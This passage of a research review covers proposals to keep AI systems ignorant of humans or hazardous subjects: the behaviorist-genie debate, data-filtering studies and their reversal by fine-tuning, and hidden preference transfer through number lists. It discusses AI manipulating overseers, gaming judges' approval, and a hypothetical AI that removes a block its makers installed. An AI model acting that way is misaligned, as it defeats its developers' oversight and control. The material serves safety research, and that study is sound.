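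An AI that follows instructions has to understand something of what its programmers intend, so it might be allowed a better model of them than of anyone else. That model would have to be good enough to interpret a request but too poor to support manipulation, and nobody has said where the limit is.

The second design needs little of the detection. Its builders know every algorithm in the AI, limit each one by hand and do not let the AI improve itself. They know what kinds of model each part can form, so they mainly have to stop the AI from building new models of people elsewhere. Human monitors could review each new subject before the AI worked on it and refuse subjects such as strategies for manipulating programmers.

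Arbital warns that keeping an AI from modelling minds would take constant vigilance, especially if the AI asked for a new area of human modelling once a second. If each of those 86,400 daily requests took one minute to check, sixty people would have to be checking at every moment, which would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts without a day off. A minute may not be long enough, since a request labelled as traffic forecasting could turn out to need a model of impatient drivers. The list of approved areas could also fail without the AI trying to get around it, because approved parts might combine into a model of a person that no monitor was ever asked to review.

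Today's neural networks do not fit the second design, because nobody has a list of the concepts that form in them during training.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, whose iterated amplification came up earlier, commented on Arbital that the behaviorist genie was unlikely ever to matter. He thought safety researchers could leave it until they had run out of urgent things to think about.

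His first reason was that the restriction would make AI much less useful. He would be shocked if people accepted so large a loss for the sake of safety, and thought they would do so only if every reasonable way of controlling AI had failed and the world, or a group that had taken it over, was very well coordinated. His second reason was that the restriction would not help much. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its builders could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He thought such a failure would mean something was deeply wrong, and that this would probably cause trouble in some other way.

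The point about the restriction's drawbacks still holds. The most widely used AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and constantly interact with people, which makes them very different from the genie. Arbital also concedes that the restriction rules out several obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value, and that most of the other work of making a genie safe would remain.

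The other point is more open to question. Christiano may be right that a system which misbehaves when it reasons about people has a deep fault, but that fault might do less damage in a system that had no knowledge of people.

### Why ignorance of people might help

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave the fullest case for building AI that does not model people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They did not claim that their arguments were decisive, but they wanted safety researchers to put more effort into practical designs of this kind, since nearly all the practical work at the time involved modeling people.

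Their main example was an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its builders are not completely sure it is safe, so they first run it on data from imaginary cities. The designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Whether the builders should trust the AI depends partly on what it knows about them. People's approval is only a rough guide to what they would want on reflection, and an AI that models its judges can aim for that approval instead.

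The judges' approval can become much less reliable if the AI learns what impresses them, even if they remain just as careful. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's designs are good and that good designs always look good to the judges. If the AI knows nothing about the judges, a bad design might fool them one time in twenty, so a design that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good. If the AI has learned what impresses them, a bad design might fool them nine times in ten, and the chance falls to 53 per cent.

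Kumar and Garrabrant described this as a loss of independent audits. They compared it to an exam, which becomes a worse measure of what a student knows about the subject as the student concentrates on past papers. Even if the AI does not model minds, its builders may end up selecting one that fools them if they reject each design that looks wrong and adjust the AI until its designs look right. But this selection happens once per round of adjustment, whereas an AI that models its judges can aim at their approval throughout its work.

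They also considered ordinary programming errors. If a mistake reversed a sign, the AI would minimise what it should maximise. An AI built to solve puzzles would then be very bad at puzzles, but one with a detailed representation of what people want might pursue the opposite. Even a small error of another kind could turn a system that models people well into one that manipulates them, because it already understands their psychology. If an AI accurately learned to care about human values, outsiders might also exploit it by threatening what people value.

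These arguments concern what happens after something else has already gone wrong, so they answer Christiano's doubt fairly well. The ban would only have to limit the damage from a deep fault, not cure the fault.

Kumar and Garrabrant raised serious difficulties with their own proposal, though. It is hard to see how to make good use of an AI that knows nothing about people. Even if it could prove any theorem or build any object atom by atom, people would still have to use those abilities to make the future better, and they might use such a powerful tool badly. They would also have to state each task precisely, because the AI could not guess what they meant, and precise instructions usually leave out something that matters.

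The AI still gets information about people from its tasks, starting with the first instruction, which is another case of entanglement. A transit system is for people, so the AI can infer something about where they live and how long they will wait from a description of a good one. It can learn something even from an abstract puzzle about whoever set it.

### Choosing what the AI learns from

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested making AIs less likely to form models of humans in the first place. An AI that learns in an automatically generated virtual world seems much less likely to form them than one that learns from human text and video. Developers could favour research on the first kind.

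This approach only requires the developers to know where the training material came from. Nobody has to recognise a model of a person in a program or in a network's activations. AlphaZero's skill at games suggests that training can work very well without any record of human play.

Most useful tasks, however, lack the complete rules that board games have. At a public discussion in February 2021, somebody asked Garrabrant how he would build a capable AI without modelling humans, given that developers usually train networks on something like every video on YouTube. He mentioned games again, and thought something close to self-play might work for mathematics and perhaps for physics. He hoped scientific problems could be turned into mathematical ones, but said this was very hard.

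The people who design the virtual world also leave traces of themselves in it when they decide what it contains and what counts as success, although far fewer than an online library contains. A developer can reduce this leakage by making the world more abstract, but this widens the gap between what the AI learns there and what people need it to do.

### What oversight teaches an AI about its overseers

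Garrabrant had that discussion with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who was sceptical of the whole approach. Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

Shah first argued that an AI's task largely determines how much it models people, whatever training method its developers use. An AI that does physics would have little use for psychology, even if people supplied the feedback. Garrabrant replied that it matters what the feedback is about. People who judge only an AI's results can often use a standard that has little to do with themselves, such as whether a prediction came true. If they also judge how the AI reached those results, they need a standard for good reasoning, and nobody knows how to write one that is correct and free of human peculiarities. The AI will therefore learn a good deal about its judges from their feedback.

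Shah accepted this. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten, a number he admitted he had made up, but would add perhaps 1 per cent for a marketing AI.

But Shah also turned the point into his main argument against the ban. If overseeing an AI's thinking teaches it about people, then a strict ban on learning about people also bans overseeing its thinking. Developers would have to let the AI discover how to reason through long trial and error, rather like evolution, and might end up with reasoning that no person could follow. Shah thought human oversight could make AI much safer, so he didn't think the ban was worth losing it.

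Garrabrant did not deny this drawback. His reason for wanting the ban had changed since 2019 and now concerned what an overseer can recognise. He thought that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to tell an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether an AI was modelling people to manipulate them or to help them. The harm is in the manipulation, but because it is too hard to distinguish from help, the ban covers all modelling of people, which an overseer might be able to detect.

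This seems to me the best reason for banning a subject much wider than the harm. A wider ban makes the overseer's job easier but still difficult, since those twenty years of work had not yet produced a detector and Garrabrant was not sure that they would. The ban may have to be wider still. A participant asked about an AI that reasons about agents in general, which might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found such reasoning less frightening than models of people, but still frightening. Shah thought that anyone who took this approach should probably forbid reasoning about agents too. Garrabrant worried that an AI might need to think about agents to do anything very powerful.

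They also disagreed about whether the ban could last as AI improved. Shah granted that an AI confined to science might be safer when only somewhat smarter than people, because it would know too little about them to plan a betrayal. But a far more intelligent AI with goals of its own might want more resources, look for them in the outside world, and learn about people very quickly. An overseen AI might by then really intend to help. Garrabrant answered that he did not want to use restricted AI forever.

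Neither Shah nor Garrabrant expected the restricted approach to succeed. Shah thought amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work and would not have put resources into the restricted approach, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales. Garrabrant thought the two approaches had different risks and was satisfied with neither, so he thought somebody should study the neglected one.

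### Whether an AI would keep its own exclusion

Yudkowsky wanted a self-modifying AI to keep its exclusions. But better predictions of people would help with almost any task, so an AI that pursues only its task has an incentive to remove any exclusion that limits those predictions.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, an online post, gives a more elaborate reason. It describes a hypothetical, very intelligent AI that values its small task and the safety of humanity, and whose makers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI reads *True Names*, a story by Vernor Vinge in which hackers pursue an opponent whose slow replies suggest that he may not be on Earth. It starts to wonder whether the people giving it instructions are what they seem. Then it notices that its thoughts stop whenever they approach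 distant superintelligences and its own values.

The AI's makers most likely installed the block to protect it. But a distant superintelligence that already controlled the AI and was pretending to be its makers would have wanted the same block. The AI cares about the real humans, so it feels obliged to remove the block and find out which explanation is true. The author concludes that exclusions are probably "metastable" in general, meaning they last only until something disturbs them.

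The story requires an AI that can notice the block and change itself, or at least build another program without it. The AI must also act on a remote possibility despite good evidence that its makers wanted the block. An AI that gave more weight to its makers' apparent wishes might report the suspicion to them and leave the block alone. Many people would prefer to build that kind of AI anyway, although nobody knows how to do it reliably.

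The story also requires the AI to suspect that a distant superintelligence has tampered with its values. A working block would prevent that suspicion, because it is a thought about distant superintelligences. The AI could plausibly start with a vaguer thought, such as that something has interfered with it, and reach the rest through subjects that nobody blocked. In that case, the exclusion fails first because the blocked concept is entangled with other subjects, and the AI's motive for removing the exclusion matters only afterwards.

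The author admits to giving only one scenario and expects valid objections to generalising from it. The author proposes instead to make sure that the AI's own defences against such influence serve human interests, but has no idea how to do that either.

The argument is strongest against adding a block to an AI that would otherwise try to learn everything useful. It is much weaker against the genie with hand-limited algorithms, as long as that genie really cannot alter itself or write other programs. An AI developed in an artificial world without people has a gap in its knowledge rather than a block to discover, and it can start to fill that gap as soon as it can observe the real world and has a reason to look.

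## Filtering training data with a small classifier

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to choose an AI's training material so that the AI would never form models of people. Developers of language models can try the same thing with any subject that people write about, by using a small classifier to find text on that subject and removing it before training starts.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce language models that knew biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for truly dangerous abilities because they could not afford to train models large enough to show those. They defined medicine mostly by the topics of medical exams, including symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology but excluding psychiatry, public health and childcare.

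### Removing words instead of documents

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A document filter discards every document that its classifier flags, while a token filter keeps the documents and removes only the flagged tokens.

The difference matters because medical text is spread across many documents. Rathi and Radford trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. By their classifier's count, only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical phrases in the documents it keeps. A model can learn from these phrases, as GPT-2 learned some French from phrases in English documents.

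Rathi and Radford dropped tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still sees a flagged token, but training ignores its error in predicting that token. If "inserted the catheter" is flagged in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", the model isn't trained to predict those three words. It still reads them when it predicts "before lunch", so it may learn something about how people use them. With removal, a blank marker replaces each flagged token, so the model never sees the flagged words, but it learns from sentences with gaps in them.

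The trained models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. For models with 521 million parameters, the share of filtered tokens ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. When the two filters reduced performance on medicine equally, the token filter consistently reduced performance on biology less than the document filter did.

The damage to the models' medical ability was measured in compute, the number of calculations that training takes. If training a filtered model takes compute C, and an unfiltered model would need only C′ to reach the same average error on medical text, the slowdown is C / C′. For the largest models, it was about 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The largest model trained without medical tokens therefore predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.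 Both filters became more effective as the models grew.

The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. Rathi and Radford gave each model an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the size. The smallest model in the series would have used about one nine-hundredth of the compute of the largest, so they seem to have extended the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one. The slowdown was around ten times smaller when they started filtering only after 40 per cent of the training.

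### What the filtered models had lost

Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models multiple-choice exams, because prediction error alone might overstate how well the filter works. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

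Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, graded the models' answers to open-ended health questions. The token-filtered models gave far fewer correct answers. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. One filtered model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism, a kind of food poisoning.

A model may need a concept to know which questions to refuse, so Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

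Rathi and Radford's explanation is that refusal only required the model to separate tokens it had trained on from tokens it had not. They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a network's activations. Probes on the filtered models distinguished medical tokens from other tokens nearly as well as probes on unfiltered models did. But in a test on the smallest models, token filtering made it much harder to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse medical questions in general, but could not easily train it to discuss one branch of medicine and refuse another.

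### Where the classifier's labels came from

The classifier that filtered the text was much smaller than the largest model trained on that text, but it had learned the concept from labels that much larger models helped to produce. This is therefore not a clear case of a weak overseer keeping a concept from a stronger system.

The labels began with Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with about nine billion parameters, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder. When a network reads a token, each of its layers produces a list of activations. People can rarely interpret a single number in this list, because a network usually spreads each distinction over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the whole list, x, as a sum of patterns:

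x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Here b is a fixed starting list, d₁ to dₙ are the patterns, and f₁ to fₙ are their strengths for the given token. The autoencoder learns b and the patterns as it is trained to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Each pattern with its strength is called a feature, and the tokens that activate a feature often have something in common that a person can name. The autoencoder for Gemma had about 16,000 features. One responded to general references to health, and another to research data about a single drug.

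An autoencoder can find medical features without medical labels, but it doesn't identify which features are medical. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote an explanation of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 used these explanations to sort the features into medical and non-medical. Rathi and Radford discarded features whose explanations fitted poorly, which left 600.

They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations above their average on it. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. The label could thus spread from "catheter" to "insert the" before it. They chose these settings mostly by looking at the results.

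Running Gemma over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so the researchers labelled a sample and trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens of it. The classifier was a linear probe on a 224-million-parameter language model that they had built for the purpose. The model processed text in both directions, because the words on either side of "virus" show whether it is meant in the medical or the computing sense. Half of the model's own training text came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

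On web pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 out of 1. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. ModernBERT-large, an existing model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812. But the same procedure labelled both the training and test examples, so the score would not reveal a mistake in Gemma's features or in Claude's reading of them. The medical exams are a better check, because their questions and answers did not come from this procedure.

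### Noisy and weak labels

To find out how much the classifier's errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of its labels and trained new models on the resulting text. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Once there were many errors, adding more made less difference.

A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by lowering its threshold, the probability above which it flags a token. Suppose a collection has 100 medical passages and 900 others, and a poor classifier with a very low threshold removes 99 of the medical passages and 700 of the others. Medicine then makes up one passage in 201 instead of one in ten. A large enough model may still learn the permitted subjects from the 200 other passages that remain. Rathi and Radford found this pattern in models of up to 521 million parameters, and aggressive filtering worked better in larger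 models. It also made the models somewhat worse at everything, so a developer who relies on a poor classifier loses text and needs more compute.

Classifiers trained on cruder labels were only slightly worse as filters. For these labels, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and every token took the label of the text around it. A developer may therefore not need a sparse autoencoder. In another experiment, a network of only 13 million parameters supplied the labels, and a 224-million-parameter classifier trained on them did better than that network. When the labels were for whole documents, the larger classifier did worse than the small network.

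The 13-million-parameter network comes closest in these experiments to an overseer that barely understands the forbidden subject, but it learned from labels that Gemma and Claude helped to make. The larger classifier had also been trained on plenty of medical text beforehand. It could probably already distinguish medicine from other subjects, and needed the weak labels only to indicate that this was the distinction to use.

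These results therefore depended on models that could already recognise medical content. People defined the subject, and large models supplied the labels used to train a small classifier. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that they used "annotators with capabilities far exceeding those of the models we trained", and that such annotators will be harder to find for larger models. If nobody had the concept yet, an autoencoder might still find a feature for it, but no one could explain the feature or mark it as forbidden.

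### Keywords and a second check

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had earlier filtered whole documents from the training data of larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, to keep out biology that could help someone build a weapon. As a fairly harmless stand-in, they used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts, who had also collected 24,453 papers on the relevant topics.

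O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model about ten times the size of the models in training, to extract scientific terms from roughly 15,000 of these papers. They used it to select terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text, then to check whether each term by itself was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Their program flagged any document that contained two or more of these terms. Once the list exists, this step takes no understanding, since the program only has to match strings of letters.

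A flagged document could then go to a second stage, a version of ModernBERT-large trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. These were web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled, papers that the experts had chosen, and versions of those papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. Most documents did not reach the second stage, so the whole process added less than 1 per cent to the compute for training.

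O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more science and more examples of questions and answers. They compared several combinations of filters:

| Filter | Web documents removed | Final-mixture documents removed | Multiple-choice score | Score without seeing the options | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
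| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added for the final mixture | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The two middle scores are for questions on the forbidden biology, where guessing gives 25 per cent. When the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, both filters lowered their scores to about that level. Adding the classifier mainly let the developers keep more harmless documents, and the general scores were a little higher. It did not clearly reduce the models' knowledge of the forbidden biology any further.

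The multiple-choice scores stayed above 25 per cent, possibly because such questions can give away their answers. Three other language models had answered 405 of the original 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405, but easier clues may remain in the rest, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining score reflects knowledge of biology rather than skill at taking tests.

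### What the errors cost

O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword list on 30,330 labelled documents, about a third of them hazardous. The list had 98.21 per cent recall and 44.02 per cent precision. At those rates, it would catch 982 of every 1,000 hazardous documents and miss 18. It would also flag roughly 1,250 harmless documents, because the 982 would be 44.02 per cent of the approximately 2,230 it flagged.

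The loss of harmless text is probably greater on the web, because hazardous documents are much rarer there. In one version, O'Brien and colleagues removed only the documents that the keyword list flagged and the classifier then scored above 0.5. This removed 0.94 per cent of the web documents, compared with 8.42 per cent for the keywords alone. If the classifier was always right, the keyword list alone removed about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one.

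The recall figure is even less certain. The keyword list had already flagged every web page in the test, so it could not miss any of them. The test included no web pages from the 91.58 per cent that the list had let through, some of which might discuss the subject in plainer words. The hazardous papers came from the collection that had supplied the keywords, or were rewritten versions of those papers.

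Even at 98 per cent recall, a lot of hazardous text would remain. The web collection had about 410 million documents. If the 0.94 per cent were the hazardous documents that the list caught, it would have missed about 70,000 others. The models still scored about the same as guessing when they could not see the answer options, so this many misses may do little harm in models of this size. Rathi and Radford warn that much more capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through.

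### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so developers also want to know how quickly this can restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. The best methods they applied to finished models lasted less than a tenth as long. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid one of these other methods.

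Rathi and Radford's largest models needed about 13 times as much text to learn the missing subject after token removal as after an unlearning method, which tries to remove a subject after training. After document filtering, they needed only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning. Token removal therefore took nearly nine times as much text to reverse as document filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medicine test and found a smaller advantage for token filtering over document filtering. In models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, the effect of token filtering lasted 1.3 to 2.2 times as long. Token filtering also did more damage to the models' answers on biology. The two studies used different model sizes and removed different shares of the text, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the advantage of token filtering looks less dependable.

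Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. At about 1 billion parameters, the model's ignorance of medicine lasted 20 times as long as with document filtering alone, and its performance on biology fell less than with token filtering. Suppression may make a good classifier more effective, but it still needs one to identify the medical documents.

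In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, and did not need to train a classifier because a public database already labelled each protein by its source organism. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, and this decline grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their performance on other proteins hardly changed. Most of the decline in the largest model came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses, whose proteins the unfiltered models had predicted best.

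Maiwald and colleagues concluded that this protection was not durable, since reversing it cost at most about $80 in computing even for the largest model. They estimated that someone who already had suitable data could also reverse the protection in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had also written that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. They expected the data to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore protects a model best when the removed text is hard for others to collect.

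### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can also use forbidden knowledge that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with the summary it came from. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. The filtered models lacked the facts but had kept the language skills and general knowledge of biology needed to use them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI, raises the same problem for models that can search the internet.

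O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a person with such a search tool could find the information without the model, so the model might add little. They also suggested that a company that keeps its model's weights private could use this limitation by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge.

Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble the activations that harmful text produces, worked better than filtering against knowledge supplied in the prompt. Models trained this way resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection than either method alone, but no combination withstood every attack tested.

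### Subjects that are hard to separate

Filtering seems to work less well against harmful tendencies than against knowledge. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made a model easier to push into harmful behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works for precise facts found in only a small part of the data, but that a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without knowing any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as apparently more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. If this is right, manipulation would be hard to filter out, because ordinary writing is full of people trying to influence each other.

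Computer security raises a similar difficulty, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work. Companies' experience offers little help so far, because the documents they publish with their models often omit how much data they filtered.

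A filter could also select text by its effect on the model instead of its subject. Rathi and Radford's classifier looked for tokens about medicine, but a model learns very little from some medical text and may learn a lot from text on other subjects. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, includes a small experiment with this alternative. The software estimated how much each token had contributed to a model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the most influential 10 per cent of tokens raised the model's error by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10 per cent was left out. Random removal is a weak baseline, and a comparison with a good subject classifier would be more informative.

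An influence filter does not need anyone to recognise the forbidden subject in the training text. But somebody who understands the subject still has to write the test, and the filter will find only text that contributes to the abilities the test measures. It might at least catch text that contributes to those abilities but looks unrelated to the subject. Nobody yet knows how much such text matters, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless documents that a filter has approved.

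## Learning a withheld concept from indirect evidence

A model may still acquire a forbidden concept after a filter removes every passage it can recognise as forbidden. Short fragments may survive in documents about other things, or the model may infer the concept from hints that never mention it. The data may also carry a signal that means nothing to a reader, such as a slight bias in a list of numbers.

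A more careful overseer could find the fragments, and a very clever one might work out what a set of hints implies. But reading the numbers would not reveal their bias, however well the overseer understood the forbidden subject.

### Traces in permitted text

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on English documents, but with a suitable prompt the model could manage some basic French. Rathi and Radford attribute this to short runs of French inside the English text. In their example, a writer says in English that he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". A filter that sorts whole pages by language would keep this page. People usually introduce a foreign phrase for readers who may not know it, so the English also gives a fair idea of what the French means, and a fragment can teach a model more than its length suggests.

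Developers of historical language models have the same problem with a concept that is much easier to define. They train a model only on text from before a chosen date, so that it contains no later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which discusses using historical models to study human thinking, warns that telling a modern model to pretend it lacks later knowledge does not reliably remove that knowledge, especially when it is only causally related to the question.

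A date is an unusually good way to identify what to exclude, because a developer can remove a physics book from 1935 without understanding any physics, but later knowledge still gets in. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes, so Levine and colleagues added a classifier to detect short sequences of words that did not belong to the period. Even so, when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, two with the wrong year. The model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If only one training token in a thousand came from after 1930, that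 would still be 260 million tokens.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports more sources of leakage, found while building TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913. Scanned books contain library stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

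More can leak in when developers train the finished model to hold a conversation, because they usually use modern examples or a modern model. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers, and after this training a smaller version of talkie wrote in the numbered-list style of web articles. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such effects with an allow-list. They took TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents and kept an answer only if all its words appeared in the source passage or on a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A program can check this without recognising any modern ideas. Old words can express a new idea, though, so the rule works only because the answers come from old documents. The questions were harder to protect. Claude Opus wrote the first thousand, and people checked them for later knowledge.

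### Inferring an unnamed city

Removing every fragment would still leave whatever the permitted documents imply together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could infer such implications during training. They further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that had already learned a great deal of geography, on statements about places with names such as "City 50337". A typical statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Santiago. City 50337 was Paris, but the training statements did not include that fact.

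Each distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance is enough to tell which point is right. Treutlein and colleagues made this harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres either way, converted half the distances to miles and rounded them to the nearest hundred. But they gave distances to 500 cities, enough for the random errors to largely cancel out. An ideal calculation would locate the city to within about ten kilometres.

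The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 5,045 statements about each of five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), including some about compass directions. They changed the code names and wording for each copy. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right answer 56 per cent of the time on average. Guessing at random among the five cities would have been right 20 per cent of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a common food in the hidden city from five choices, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57 per cent.

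GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on questions about the hidden cities. Its typical error in predicting distances to faraway cities was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5. Both models are several generations old, so 56 per cent is not a limit on what language models can do. Treutlein and colleagues thought the ability might improve with scale, but noted that the two models might differ in more than size.

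Some failures came from the models' prior knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city, so the researchers used only famous cities in the main experiment. An obscure withheld fact may likewise be harder to infer than a famous one, because the model gives a better-known answer that roughly fits.

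An overseer would have had nothing to read during the inference, because the models answered without writing out any reasoning. Their prompts contained only the question, not the distances. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the statements into GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it reason in writing, it did no better than the baseline. The model seems to have formed the connection through the weight updates.

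However, the experiment made one part of the task easy. The researchers told the model in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, that a company used codes for real cities, so the model only had to attach a new label to a city it already knew. In another test, the researchers gave no such label. The model saw pairs of numbers that came from one of two hidden rules, such as "subtract 1" or "multiply by 3", and later had to pick out both rules from a list. It beat the baseline but did poorly. Here too, it already knew subtraction and multiplication. These experiments show that a model can recover a hidden fact by using concepts it has, which is easier than forming a concept it lacks.

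Treutlein and colleagues did not expect 2024 models to recover dangerous knowledge from indirect evidence, because that would require much more complex inferences. Real training data also contains many irrelevant documents, though its variety might help a model as well as hinder it.

### Preferences carried by numbers

An overseer with a map could have worked out what the distances meant. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and tried to find out when the effect occurs.

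The teacher is a model whose system prompt says that it loves cats. It continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers and separators. The student is another copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats. The experimenters train the student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, then ask for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

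When the experiment used wolves instead of cats, the model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training and, in one version of the experiment, 50.4 per cent afterwards. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

The filtered lists contained nothing about wolves, so an expert on wolves could read all 10,000 and have no reason to object to any of them. The student learned from a small difference in which digits the teacher chose, and the meaning of that difference depended on the weights that teacher and student shared.

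A short calculation shows why shared weights can have this effect. Let the student have weights w, and let the teacher have weights w + d, where d is a small change that gave it a liking for wolves. On an input x, their outputs differ by approximately J(x)d, where J(x) is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. Suppose the student now takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, with the squared difference as the error. The step is

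s = k × Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)d,

where k is a small positive number, the sum runs over the inputs, and ᵀ means that the rows and columns of the table change places. To find out whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did, multiply the two changes together, weight by weight, and add up the results:

d · s = k × Σ |J(x)d|².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. If the teacher's outputs differ at all from the student's on these inputs, the student moves at least partly towards the teacher, even if every input is a list of numbers. If d was a small training step towards a preference for wolves, the student's step also slightly increases its preference for wolves. The calculation fails when the student starts from different weights. Its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the table J(x) is different too, so imitating the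 teacher on numbers is not guaranteed to move the student towards a preference for wolves.

The calculation gives a direction but not a size, and it covers only one tiny step. When Nief and colleagues gave the teacher an instruction instead of altering its weights, and trained the student over many steps on a sample of the teacher's numbers, the result was fragile.

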